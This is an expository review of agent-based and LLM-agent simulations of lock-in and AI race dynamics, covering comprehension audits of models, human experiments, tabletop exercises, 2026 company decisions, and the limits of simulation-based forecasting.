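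One way to test for memorisation is to change a game's payoffs so that the familiar response is no longer the best choice. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally, both get nothing after a rejection. In his version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so it should reject any offer below 40. Only one of the 12 models, the only one trained for reasoning, set its threshold at 40. Two moved their thresholds part of the way towards 40, and two moved theirs away from it. The other models might have been repeating a familiar pattern or might have failed to work out the payoffs, but either way a modeller could not assume that they would respond to incentives.

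Bin Tareaf also ran a naming game with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five games. The agents agreed quickly when they all saw the names in the same order. When each saw them in a different order, seven of the eight models took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long to agree, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Part of the apparent convention was therefore a shared response to the order of the list, an effect Flint Ashery and colleagues had avoided by shuffling the letters.

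### Language models in the AI race

Agents in the naming game only have to match a partner, but in the race between two AI companies, which lasts nine rounds on average, they have to track both companies' progress and their own growing risk of a setback. A model can make a valid move without tracking any of this correctly, so Pham and colleagues tested whether their model understood the game before interpreting its behaviour. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, 41 questions about the game in several forms and collected 685 answers.

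| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| **Recall a rule** | 97% |
| **Look up the payoff for one round** | 100% |
| **Work out the final result** | 53% |
| **Reconstruct the current position** | 37% |
| **Update the position after a move** | 22% |
| **Calculate an expected payoff** | 17% |

The model got the rules right but could not reliably apply them as the race went on. Showing it a verified calculation raised its accuracy on numerical questions from 52% to 76%. Because half a step decides who wins the prize, an agent that wrongly calculates that it is behind may keep playing Unsafe, and a researcher could easily mistake that for lock-in.

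Pham and colleagues did not give these questions to the seven newer models whose races they analysed, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Those models may track the game much better.

Qwen's moves also changed when the description changed but the game did not. In one test, when a card listed the immediate consequences of each combination of moves, the share of Unsafe moves rose from 52% to 61%, although the margins of error overlap. Only 3% of first-round moves differed, so most of the gap developed later in the race.

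In another test, the prompt described the race through eight stories and replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. When P meant Safe, six stories produced different behaviour from a plain description, with a largest gap of 34 percentage points. When Q meant Safe, the story made no difference. Pham and colleagues treat this result cautiously because the model failed the comprehension test for these prompts, updating the position correctly only 12.5% of the time. All the stories led to the same first moves, so a researcher who saw only the later rounds could attribute the differences to path dependence within the race when a change of wording had triggered them.

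The newer language models had little in common. The table compares five of them with Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, in which companies copy successful rivals. Each figure for a language model comes from 20 players in ten races.

| Share of Unsafe moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evolutionary model** | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| **GPT-5 nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |
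| **GPT-5.4 nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. The agents were not copying successful rivals over many races, as players in the evolutionary model do, so a mismatch with that model doesn't mean that a language model played badly. But a simulation based on GPT-5 nano would suggest that companies mostly act safely at any level of risk, while one based on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would suggest the opposite.

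Most of the models were also less varied than people. Pham and colleagues ran a clustering program on the first five rounds of 420 model records and 340 human ones, and found eleven common patterns of play. The human records included all eleven. Every Claude Opus 5 record fitted one of two patterns, and 95% of GPT-5 nano's records fitted one of three. GPT-5.4 nano was an exception, with more than half of its records fitting no common pattern.

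This lack of variety could make lock-in look more likely than it is among people. If agents rarely try anything different, a population settles sooner and has fewer dissenters who might lead it out of lock-in. But companies that use many copies of one model do have this uniformity, so the risk is real for them.

### A checklist for simulations with LLM agents

Pham and colleagues' audit has four levels, which other modellers can use as a checklist.

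| Check | How to carry it out | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| **The program applies the rules correctly** | Play some games with fixed moves and compare the results with a calculation by hand | A coding error makes a state impossible to leave |
| **The model can follow the game** | Ask the model that will play to recall the rules, reconstruct the position, update it and work out the result | Mistakes about the position look like a stubborn strategy |
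| **Choices survive rewording** | Change the wording, the labels and the order of the options while keeping the payoffs the same | A preference for a word or a letter looks like a convention |
| **Behaviour resembles that of the people represented** | Compare whole sequences of moves and their variety, not just averages | Uniform agents settle faster than people would |

If a model fails at one level, its results at later levels are hard to interpret. For instance, if the model cannot follow the game, an average that matches the human one may be a coincidence. A researcher who studies AI systems in their own right, rather than as stand-ins for people, can leave out the human comparison but should test the models and prompts that companies use.

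Researchers studying lock-in should also repeat the simulation with other models and, for each state that might be locked in, start some runs with every agent already in that state. Flint Ashery and colleagues did both, and so discovered that Llama 3.1 did not stay on Q.

### Companies played by their own models

Language models can also play richer games, in which they read about world events, negotiate and explain their decisions. In one role-play from May 2026, Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each played the company that built it. Each turn represented a year. The companies could buy computing power, invest, build influence, lobby their governments or try to weaken a rival, and they could message one another. Juries of Claude, GPT and Gemini checked the proposed actions, scored how well aligned each company's behaviour was, and updated the values of the American and Chinese governments.

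Over dozens of runs, Claude's company improved the most over its starting score, and runs with messages scored higher on general prosperity. DeepSeek's company became more transparent and democratic than its initial description suggested, and the designers do not know why.

These results do not show whether a race or a period of cooperation would last. Each run had only three turns, which the designers say is too short for claims about long-term equilibrium. The program also let an actor's values move by at most 5 points per turn on a 100-point scale, so no company could move more than 15 points from its starting values in a run, whatever its model chose. Values may therefore look stable in such a simulation only because of this limit.

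Claude's lead is also hard to interpret. It could come from the model, from Anthropic's starting resources, or from a jury that included Claude. The designers could separate these explanations by rotating the models so that each plays every company, and by using judges that are not players. The scoring formula would still matter, because changing the weight on alignment changed which strategies the models pursued.

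With four scenarios, each run with and without messages and with two scoring formulas, 48 runs would allow only three for each of the 16 combinations. Detailed prompts make this small number of runs a bigger problem, because every extra fact about a company might also explain the result. Pham and colleagues found that changing one description of an executive's attitude to risk from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe moves by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

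Being developed by a company doesn't make a model a good stand-in for that company either. Anthropic trained Claude to answer users, not to predict what Anthropic's managers would do under pressure from investors or a government. To justify using a model this way, researchers would have to compare its choices with decisions the company has made, preferably ones too recent to be in the training data.

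## Checking models against people, expert games and events

A simulation can run without errors and still not describe any real company, government or AI system, so researchers compare it with evidence in two steps. They first calibrate the model by setting its parameters so that its output matches observed data. They then validate it by testing it against data that nobody used to build or calibrate it.

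### Why calibration data cannot also test the model

Suppose a researcher observes companies whose rivals earn 50 points more than they do, and finds that 62% copy the rival. The Fermi rule produces that figure when β is about 0.01, so she sets β to 0.01. The model then predicts that 73% of companies will copy a rival that earns 100 points more. She can test this prediction on companies she has not yet studied, and if only 55% of them copy, the model has failed. She can't use the 62% to test the model because she chose β to match it.

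Models with more parameters need a program to search for parameter values. *Recipes for calibration and validation of agent-based models in cancer biomedicine* (2023) describes calibration as minimising the distance between simulated and real measurements, and notes that researchers have no shared way to quantify how valid an agent-based model is. A small distance can be misleading because a flexible model may match its data by accident, a problem called overfitting. For example, a curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through one data point for each of three risk levels, wherever those points lie. *FREIDA* (2023), a framework for building models from expert knowledge, suggests that one way to counter overfitting is to calibrate on some parts of the evidence and test on the rest.

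*Adaptive Agents and Data Quality in Agent-Based Financial Markets* (2023) treats calibration as part of validation, so a model that is "validated" in this sense may never have been tested on new data. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) reports that recent work has questioned validating simulations with LLM agents by plausibility or by selected demonstrations. It also examines whether a poor fit comes from the wrong settings or from a limit in the model's structure that no settings could fix.

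Test data for research on lock-in should include attempts to leave a state, because a model can match how often actors make each choice and still be wrong about how long they keep making it.

### People playing the AI race

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people played their nine-round race between two companies. The main analysis covers 338 people recruited online, who each played one race against a stranger, with 100 points worth £2. The data supported neither of the two preregistered hypotheses. The first was that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. The second was that people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, would predict Unsafe play.

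The table compares people's choices from the second round onwards with the evolutionary model at its reference settings, β = 2 and μ = 0.02.

| Share of Unsafe moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evolutionary model** | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| **People** | 64% | 56% | 56% |

The model's largest change comes between 60% and 90%, where people's behaviour did not change at all.

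The model had one partial success. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% condition after people did not behave as their original model predicted. An updated model predicted clearer differences at a lower risk, and people did play Unsafe more often at 10%. But they collected the 10% data later and from a different mix of people, about 69% of whom were South African, compared with 23% at 60%. The differences between risk levels were not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

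Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. Patterns found this way need to be confirmed with new data, because anyone who looks for enough of them will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that people responded to their rival's last move. In one regression, a rival's Unsafe move more than doubled the odds of playing Unsafe in the next round, which corresponds to playing Unsafe roughly 67% of the time after an Unsafe move and 46% after a Safe one. Even if the rival's move caused the whole difference, the reaction would soon fade. One extra Unsafe move would raise the rival's chance of playing Unsafe by 21 percentage points in the next round, and that would raise the first player's chance by only about 4 points in the round after.

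The estimated size of this effect also depends on the statistical method. The preregistered method, which accounts for some pairs playing Unsafe more often than others in general, gave an estimate less than half as large, and it fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.057).

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, although the paper's title emphasises it. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis took first-round choices into account, and not significant otherwise (*p* = 0.11). After a player's own Unsafe move, being behind did not raise the odds.

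People who played Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to play it later. This could be path dependence, in which an early move influences the rest of the race, or some people could be more reckless throughout. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by having a computer choose some players' first moves at random.

### What a noisy fit means for persistence

Fernández Domingos and Han also calibrated the evolutionary model to the human results. They fixed the mutation rate μ at 0.05, and the best fit had a selection strength β of 0.01, compared with the reference value of 2. At 0.01, payoffs have little effect on any single decision. A company has a 38% chance of copying a rival that earns 50 points less than it does.

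This much noise can remove lock-in. At a maximum risk of 60%, with β = 2 and μ = 0.02, a large population that uses only Always Safe and Always Unsafe ends up almost entirely Safe or almost entirely Unsafe, depending on where it starts.

When 90% of companies are Safe, Safe companies earn about 7 points more than Unsafe ones. But with β at 0.01 and μ at 0.05, once every company has had one chance to revise its strategy, copying has added only 0.3 percentage points to the Safe share, while random choices have removed 2. The Safe majority therefore shrinks, and the population ends up about a quarter Safe wherever it starts.

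The mutation rate matters here because Fernández Domingos and Han chose it rather than estimating it. With β still at 0.01, the Safe state would survive if μ were below about 1%.

The experiment does not rule out lock-in among real companies. Participants played one race each and could not see how anyone outside their pair had fared, so they had no chance to copy successful players. The fitted β measures how mixed their play was and is weak evidence of how firmly a company would hold to a strategy over years. A low β can also result from a fault in the model's structure. If people's choices depend on their position in the race but the model's four strategies do not, calibration will treat that dependence as noise.

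The calibrated model hasn't passed an independent test either. Fernández Domingos and Han chose its strategies after analysing the same choices they fitted it to, and they report no test on held-back data. They could calibrate it on the 10% and 90% conditions and see how well it predicts the 60% condition. A better test for lock-in would pair people with a computer that plays Unsafe for several rounds and then switches to Safe, and measure how quickly the people switch too.

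### How many people it takes to overturn a convention

An earlier experiment did test whether people would leave a settled state. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, put 194 people into ten online groups to play a naming game like the one LLM agents later played. The players typed names for a pictured face and won or lost real money. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a new one.

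In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end, and earlier converts had gone back to the old one. In the other five, 72% to 100% adopted the new name when confederates made up 25% to 27% of the group, and everyone did when they made up 31%. One group where the new name failed had just one fewer confederate than a group where it succeeded. The conventions therefore recovered when confederates made up as much as 21% of the group, but not when they made up 25% or more.

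Centola and colleagues explain the threshold with a model in which people remember their last 12 interactions and choose the name most likely to match. Suppose committed members make up 20% of a large group and everyone else still uses the old name. The chance that an ordinary member chooses the new name is then only about 1%, if a coin toss settles ties, and the process stalls with few converts. If committed members make up 27%, the chance is about 5%. Those converts raise the new name's share to 31%, which increases the chance to 8.5%, and conversion accelerates. The tipping point in this calculation is about 24%, close to the 24.3% that Centola and colleagues obtained from their simulations of large groups.

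In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, Centola says the team developed a model to predict the critical mass and then tested it. The test only partly validates the model, because the researchers set the memory length using participants' choices in the same ten groups. With a memory of five interactions, the calculation above would put the tipping point between 16% and 17%. So the experiment independently supports the existence of a tipping point, but its location at about 25% partly results from calibration. The test is still stronger than the one for the race model, because the researchers calibrated on individual choices and then predicted what whole groups would do.

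Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% threshold to be universal, and point out that people can be emotionally attached to real customs. Flint Ashery and colleagues, whose LLM agents had widely varying thresholds, cite estimates from real societies that range from 0.3% to 40%. Near the threshold, the rest of the population matters too. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* simulated 1,000 people and found that a new behaviour never spread within 50,000 steps if the committed minority was below 19%, but spread quickly above 25%. Between those values, the delay depended heavily on the share of "explorers" in the population.

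Real agreement may also be less durable than models suggest. *The emergence of consensus* notes that most models treat consensus as an absorbing state, although attitudes to unmarried couples and same-sex relationships have changed within decades. The experiment could not detect such slow changes, because each group played only briefly and had no reason to prefer one name to another.

### Experts playing governments and companies

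People can role-play the global development of AI, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) analyses 43 sessions of the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players in four teams, representing the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies.

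Each turn covers two years, and the teams choose their moves at the same time. A team can take two policy actions, described in its own words, and divide its research effort between projects. It can keep either kind of move secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The teams compete to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team deploys such a system, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

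When research was public, the companies in these games almost always raced. Companies usually sided with their own governments, and teams often stole one another's research. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, so there was no single winner. Teams rarely agreed to slow down, and they commonly broke the agreements they made. In almost all sessions, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team a chance to delay because of safety concerns, but no team took it. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader.

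Gruetzemacher and colleagues frequently saw a lagging state start such a conflict to stop the leader from making its dominance and values permanent. Fear of lock-in could therefore cause a war even if the leader would never have achieved it. The researchers now consider an agreement that guarantees each government's autonomy critical to a good outcome. The exercise cannot show whether a winner's dominance would have lasted, because play stops soon after deployment.

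These results are useful mainly for checking what a model leaves out. The nine-round race has no theft, no governments and no attacks on the leader, all of which players regularly introduced. This check resembles face validation, which *Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025) describes as asking experts whether a model's results look like the real system. The results can't be used to set parameter values, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly report how common an outcome was in phrases such as "quite a few games".

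The players were mostly students, researchers, employees and conference visitors rather than the people who make these decisions. In 39 of the 43 sessions, at least some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Such players know the arguments about AI races and may act them out. They also know that the exercise will soon end, so they can break an agreement on the last turn with few consequences, whereas a real company would still have to deal with its regulators and rivals afterwards.

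The facilitators had even more influence. The three who ran the sessions also helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they had written records for only 17 sessions. They acknowledge that their own assumptions may have pushed stories in particular directions. Some results also follow from the rules. The designers made companies race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, so governments could be expected to lag behind, as they usually did. When teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could privately ask each team whether it wanted to defect, which may have prompted some to do so. Sessions run by another team with different rules would help separate the players' behaviour from the designers' expectations.

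### What AI companies did in 2026

Researchers can also check the models against events in 2026, without depending on volunteers or facilitators. Several decisions by AI companies look like the copying strategies in the evolutionary model, but each decision has other plausible explanations.

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic could be acting as a Conditionally Safe company, responding to rivals that had kept developing. The change also fits the commitment model, in which a company breaks a promise when the expected penalty is smaller than the gain. The new condition depends on Anthropic's position in the race, which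 none of the four strategies takes into account.

In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). A company that copies its rival would respond to a Safe move this way. But OpenAI might have wanted evaluators for its own reasons or hoped to avoid stricter regulation. A company that intended to keep taking risks could also make the promise if it expected little penalty for breaking it.

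Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. If nothing else penalises a breach, the commitment model predicts that signing will not change what companies do. But reputational damage could act as a penalty, and the companies might also have signed because each expected the others to, as in a coordination game. The signatures alone are not enough to tell which of these cases applies.

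Another decision that month went against the pattern in Intelligence Rising. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision shows that a leading company will sometimes delay a release over safety, although GPT-6.1 Astra is not the radically transformative AI of the exercise. In the race model, a high enough risk to the company itself would explain the delay without reference to its rivals.

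More events of the same kind might not settle which model is right. Conditionally Safe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe companies differ only in their first move, and nobody can say which decision counts as the first round of the real race. Researchers would also have to decide whether a promise to admit evaluators counts as a Safe move or only as a statement about future moves. If they decide after seeing which answer suits their model, they are using the event to calibrate the model and cannot also count it as a test.

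An event would be more informative if the models predicted different responses to it. For example, OpenAI or Anthropic might withdraw its evaluators. The other company should soon do the same if the two are copying each other, but it should keep its evaluators if it accepted them because it feared an accident. Researchers could publish such predictions now, with a deadline for each response, and then test the models against future events.

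## What simulation results can and cannot say about real probabilities

If 66 out of 100 runs of a simulation end in lock-in, that figure describes how the program behaves and can't be taken as the real probability of lock-in. It depends on which parameter values the modeller tried and on how the model works, and the modeller may have had little evidence for either.

### What the share of runs measures

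The nine-round AI race can produce almost any figure. Suppose companies have only two strategies, always Safe and always Unsafe, half start with Safe, and they copy whichever strategy earns more. With the payoffs from the earlier section, the population ends up entirely Unsafe if the maximum risk of a setback is below about 66%, and entirely Safe if it is higher. A modeller who doesn't know the real risk might draw a value at random for each run.

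| Range from which the modeller draws the maximum risk | Share of runs that end Unsafe |
|---|---|
| 10% to 60% | 100% |
| 0% to 100% | 66% |
| 50% to 100% | 32% |
| 70% to 100% | 0% |

The companies follow the same rules in every row. More runs would not help either. *Agent-Based Modelling* (2020), an overview of the method and its use for diseases, distinguishes chance variation between runs from uncertainty about the parameters. Extra runs reduce only the chance variation, and the statistical bounds in the section on defining lock-in also cover only that variation.

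A similar problem came up in the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a forecast of how far AI could accelerate its own improvement. The author agreed that one parameter was much more uncertain than his simulation allowed, and that a wider range would put more probability on extreme outcomes. He saw this as a weakness in his estimate of that parameter, not in the model.

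A wider range cannot correct a mistake in the model's structure (its actors, options and rules). In the race model with a maximum risk of 60%, adding two copying strategies reduced the possible end states from two to one. Sampling every parameter of the two-strategy version would not have revealed this.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal describes a case where a model's structure had a large effect on its forecast. The model is one of those behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. It projects the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a person would need. In one version, the first doubling of that length takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. An infinite number of doublings would then take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the projected length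 becomes infinite in under four years whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user cut the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the forecast distribution for the arrival of AI that outperforms human coders still peaked in 2026, although its median was 2035.

The forecasters drew many parameters at random for each run but at first kept the 10% fixed. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, they acknowledge a few mistakes but reject most of the criticism and deny that the problems make the model bad.

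### Fifteen companies that may decide alike

Suppose several AI companies sign a safety agreement that holds only if all of them honour it. Each does so with probability 0.9.

| Number of companies | All cooperate if they decide independently | All cooperate if they always decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 15 | 21% | 90% |

In the middle column, agreements become less likely to hold as more companies join only because 0.9 is multiplied by itself, which assumes independence. The model contains no other reason for the decline, such as the difficulty of monitoring a large group, so a modeller who reported it as a finding would be restating the assumption.

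Real companies are probably somewhere between the two columns, because they follow the same news, face some of the same regulators, and may rely on the same AI systems. If the fifteen companies take advice from three language models, and companies using the same model always make the same choice, all fifteen cooperate 0.9³ = 73% of the time.

Assuming that companies decide independently can also make a model understate the chance that they all break an agreement. If each of the fifteen companies has a 10% chance of breaking it, the chance that all of them do is one in a quadrillion when they decide independently and 10% when they all decide alike. An average of 13.5 companies honour the agreement in both cases, so researchers could not tell the cases apart from how often individual companies keep their word, and would need data on how often companies break their word together.

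### Periods are not years

In the section on how actors adapt, the ten-actor population stays on the inferior convention for about 16,000 periods on average. How long that is in real time depends on how often the actors revise their choices.

| Actors revise | Average time on the inferior convention |
|---|---|
| Every minute | 11 days |
| Every day | 44 years |
| Every year | 16,000 years |

The duration in the first row would hardly count as lock-in, while the one in the last row is longer than recorded history. All three rows use the same model, so a forecast needs outside evidence of how long a step lasts. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) makes each step one quarter, largely because economic statistics come out quarterly. Nobody publishes a comparable series on how often AI companies reconsider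 their promises.

A simulation may need to let AI agents and institutions revise their behaviour at different rates. Han and colleagues expect AI systems to change their behaviour at an unprecedented rate, whereas institutions may take years to change a rule. If AI agents revise every minute and their regulator meets once a year, the agents go through 525,600 periods between meetings, which is enough time to leave a state that lasts 16,000 periods about 33 times. A simulation in which agents and regulators all revise once per round would not capture this.

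Fast revision shortens lock-in only if each revision is a new chance to try something else. An agent that receives the same prompt every minute at temperature 0 should give the same answer every time. It could then stay in the same state for years despite making half a million decisions a year.

### Why a better estimate may not be enough

Even with the right clock, researchers would have no past cases to check their probabilities against, because nobody has observed a permanent lock-in caused by AI. A weather forecaster who predicts a 70% chance of rain, by contrast, can check how often it rained on similar days. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) quotes a definition of "deep uncertainty" that fits this situation: analysts do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities of its parameter values, or how to value the possible outcomes.

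Different mechanisms can also produce the same pattern. If every company uses protocol Y, the companies may be stuck with it, or Y may suit them better. Both explanations fit the present equally well but lead to different predictions. After a large temporary subsidy for protocol X, companies that had been stuck with Y would stay with X, while companies that Y suited better would return to Y. A good match with existing data is therefore not enough to choose a model for forecasting.

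New capabilities may change the game while the actors are playing it. In the ten-actor example, the payoff for matching is 3 on the better convention and 2 on the inferior one. If a new AI tool raised the first payoff from 3 to 5, three simultaneous errors would be enough to leave the inferior convention instead of five, and the average wait before leaving would drop from 16,000 periods to 87. A forecast made before the tool existed would then be wrong, even if all its numbers had been accurate at the time.

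Actors may also read the forecast and respond to it, a problem called reflexivity. In the protocol game, a company prefers X if it expects more than a third of the others to use it. If all the companies believe a forecast that only 20% will choose X, they all choose Y, but if they believe a forecast of 50%, they all choose X. In both cases, the forecast helps bring about the outcome. A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts, as when opponents of a rule are warned that it will soon be impossible to repeal and so repeal it in time.

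Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios of gradual human disempowerment for leaving out such responses. He compares them to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail cause the failure by withdrawing their money. He also points to existing resistance to AI, including hunger strikes and writers' strikes. His historical comparisons make a response plausible, but they do not show how strong it would be, which a forecaster would need to know.

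### What calibration achieved with plenty of data

Economists have had some success forecasting with agent-based models, using a kind of data that researchers on lock-in do not have. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2022), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, used national accounts, census data and business records to model a small open economy. They describe their model as the first agent-based model to compete with standard economic models at forecasting data outside the sample used to build it.

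Wiese and colleagues extended this approach to 38 countries, with one simulated person or firm for every 1,000 real ones. They calibrated the parameters they could not observe directly, such as those that determine how much firms plan to produce. The model then forecast GDP, inflation, investment and two kinds of consumption over three years. In 33 of the countries, it had lower errors than the comparison models on all five measures.

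The comparison models were Poledna and colleagues' model and a simple formula that predicts each value from the previous one. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) points out that economic forecasts have improved only modestly over decades and the standard central bank models are no better than simple benchmarks beyond one quarter. Matching the central bank models is therefore a limited achievement, and *BeforeIT.jl* (2025) reports that agent-based models often need more extensive calibration to do it.

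Three years is also only 12 quarterly steps of the model. A forecast of lock-in might have to cover thousands of steps and predict a change that has never happened, and data from ordinary quarters contain little information about such a change.

In epidemiology, researchers had much less data at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, asked 16 groups to predict what would happen over six months in an American county of about 100,000 people. The groups contributed 17 models. Most were agent-based or compartmental models, the latter of which track how many people are healthy, infected or recovered. If workplaces stayed closed, the combined prediction was a median of 73 deaths, with the middle half of the distribution ranging from 12 to 228. In 84 real counties that had stayed closed,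 the median was 48 reported deaths and the middle half ranged from 27 to 71. The predicted median was about the right size, but the predicted range was very wide, even though researchers already knew a great deal about how epidemics spread.

### What models can show without a probability

Modellers can reasonably reply that people who reject simulations still have to make assumptions. Someone who considers lock-in unlikely is assuming something about how fast actors revise their choices and whether they choose alike, but a program makes those assumptions visible. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* reports that specialists in deep uncertainty do not think people need precise predictions to make reasonable decisions, and simulations can help with such decisions.

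An existence proof shows that something can happen under stated conditions. Han and colleagues describe models in which a small fraction of agents that always cooperate is enough to stabilise cooperation in a whole population. The benefit depends on how strongly payoffs influence agents' decisions to copy one another, so the result doesn't show how often this would work in practice. But it gives researchers a reason to test a few reliably cooperative AI agents before concluding that every agent must be reliable.

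A single counterexample can refute a claim that something must happen. The pricing programs that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied kept prices high without communicating, which refutes the claim that sellers must communicate to do so. Similarly, the Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the letter Q after they had all adopted it, so a convention does not have to persist once everybody follows it. Neither result shows how common such cases are.

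Even when models give very different estimates of a problem's size, the same response may work best in most of them. Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017), in *Essential information*, ran 37 published models of Ebola, each starting with 10 infectious people in a population of 10,000. The average number of cases ranged from 184 to 9,887, depending on the model. Li and colleagues then compared five measures, each of which changed the relevant rate by 30%. Reducing transmission at funerals was the best measure in 22 models and one of the best two in 29.

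Li and colleagues also estimated that knowing which model was right, and choosing the best measure for it, would reduce cases by 11% on average. Knowing only the right structure, such as whether the model should represent hospitals and funerals separately, would reduce them by 9%. Most of the debate had been about whether the outbreak would be large or small, but knowing only that would do little to improve the choice of measure, reducing cases by 1%.

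The same models can identify thresholds. Reducing transmission in the wider community was the best measure in 10 of the models if it cut transmission by 30%, but in 32 if it cut transmission by 50% and the other measures stayed at 30%. Officials could then ask whether a 50% cut was feasible, even if they didn't know how many people would fall ill. Thresholds in models of lock-in can be useful in the same way. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, false certainty depends on how much an AI and its users trust each other, so researchers know to measure that trust.

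Shea and colleagues found similar agreement about COVID-19. Their models gave widely different numbers of infections for immediate reopening, but all of them ranked it as the option with the most infections. However, *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control* found that the best response to Ebola also depended on the budget and how well each measure worked. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* treated each model's ranking as a vote and found that biased models could make the result less reliable.

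Researchers could use simulations to compare ways of preventing lock-in. They could test, for example, whether a cheap translator between protocols works better than a subsidy when companies copy one another, choose best replies or deal only with neighbours. If the translator worked better under all three rules at the same cost, a government would have a reason to prefer it without knowing how likely lock-in was.

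Models can also suggest early indicators that a particular outcome is approaching. In the section on institutions, a rule's supporters gained two percentage points of the vote each year until they could block repeal. Their vote share would be a useful indicator, since opponents could act when it reached 46% instead of waiting until 50%. An indicator can also show that a model no longer applies. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) treated a set of projections as out of date once a variant that the modellers had not anticipated made up at least half of cases nationally.

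### Methods for working within the limits

An ensemble combines the results of several models. Suppose one model predicts 100 to 200 cases and another predicts 900 to 1,000. Averaging the two lower ends and the two upper ends gives 500 to 600, a range that is unlikely under either model. The Scenario Modeling Hub, which combined several teams' COVID-19 projections, mostly averaged the models' probabilities instead. This method would keep both ranges as possibilities.

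Howerton and colleagues checked the Hub's 95% intervals, which should contain the true figure 95% of the time. In weeks when the assumptions were close to reality, the ensemble's intervals contained it 78% to 80% of the time, compared with 40% to 42% for the typical single model. The ensemble was still overconfident, but much less so than the typical single model.

An ensemble of models cannot correct a mistake that all its members share. Many models of the AI race, for example, assume a single winner. Agreement among ten such models would be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten models with different assumptions.

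With history matching, researchers account for uncertainty about parameters by ruling out every setting that cannot reproduce past data within the margin of error and keeping the rest, instead of looking for the single best one. The researcher in the previous section set the selection strength β to 0.01 because 62% of companies copied a rival that earned 50 points more. If the margin of error is 8 percentage points, any β between about 0.003 and 0.017 fits. The model then predicts that 58% to 84% of companies would copy a rival that earns 100 points more, instead of 73%.

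Large agent-based models are often too slow to run at every setting. *Uncertainty Quantification for Agent Based Models* (2024), a tutorial that uses a model of sheep and wolves, therefore recommends emulators, which are fast statistical approximations of the full model. If comparing the results with past data rules out every setting, something is wrong with the model's structure. But past data can rule out a setting only if it would have affected past outcomes, so a parameter that matters only after an AI company has become dominant would remain as uncertain as before.

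In scenario discovery, researchers run a model under a wide range of assumptions and look for simple conditions that separate runs ending in lock-in from the rest. In the two-strategy AI race, if companies start with a mix of Safe and Unsafe strategies, the initial mix decides the outcome only when the maximum risk is between 51.5% and 92.1%. Unlike the percentages in the first table, these limits do not depend on how often the modeller samples each value.

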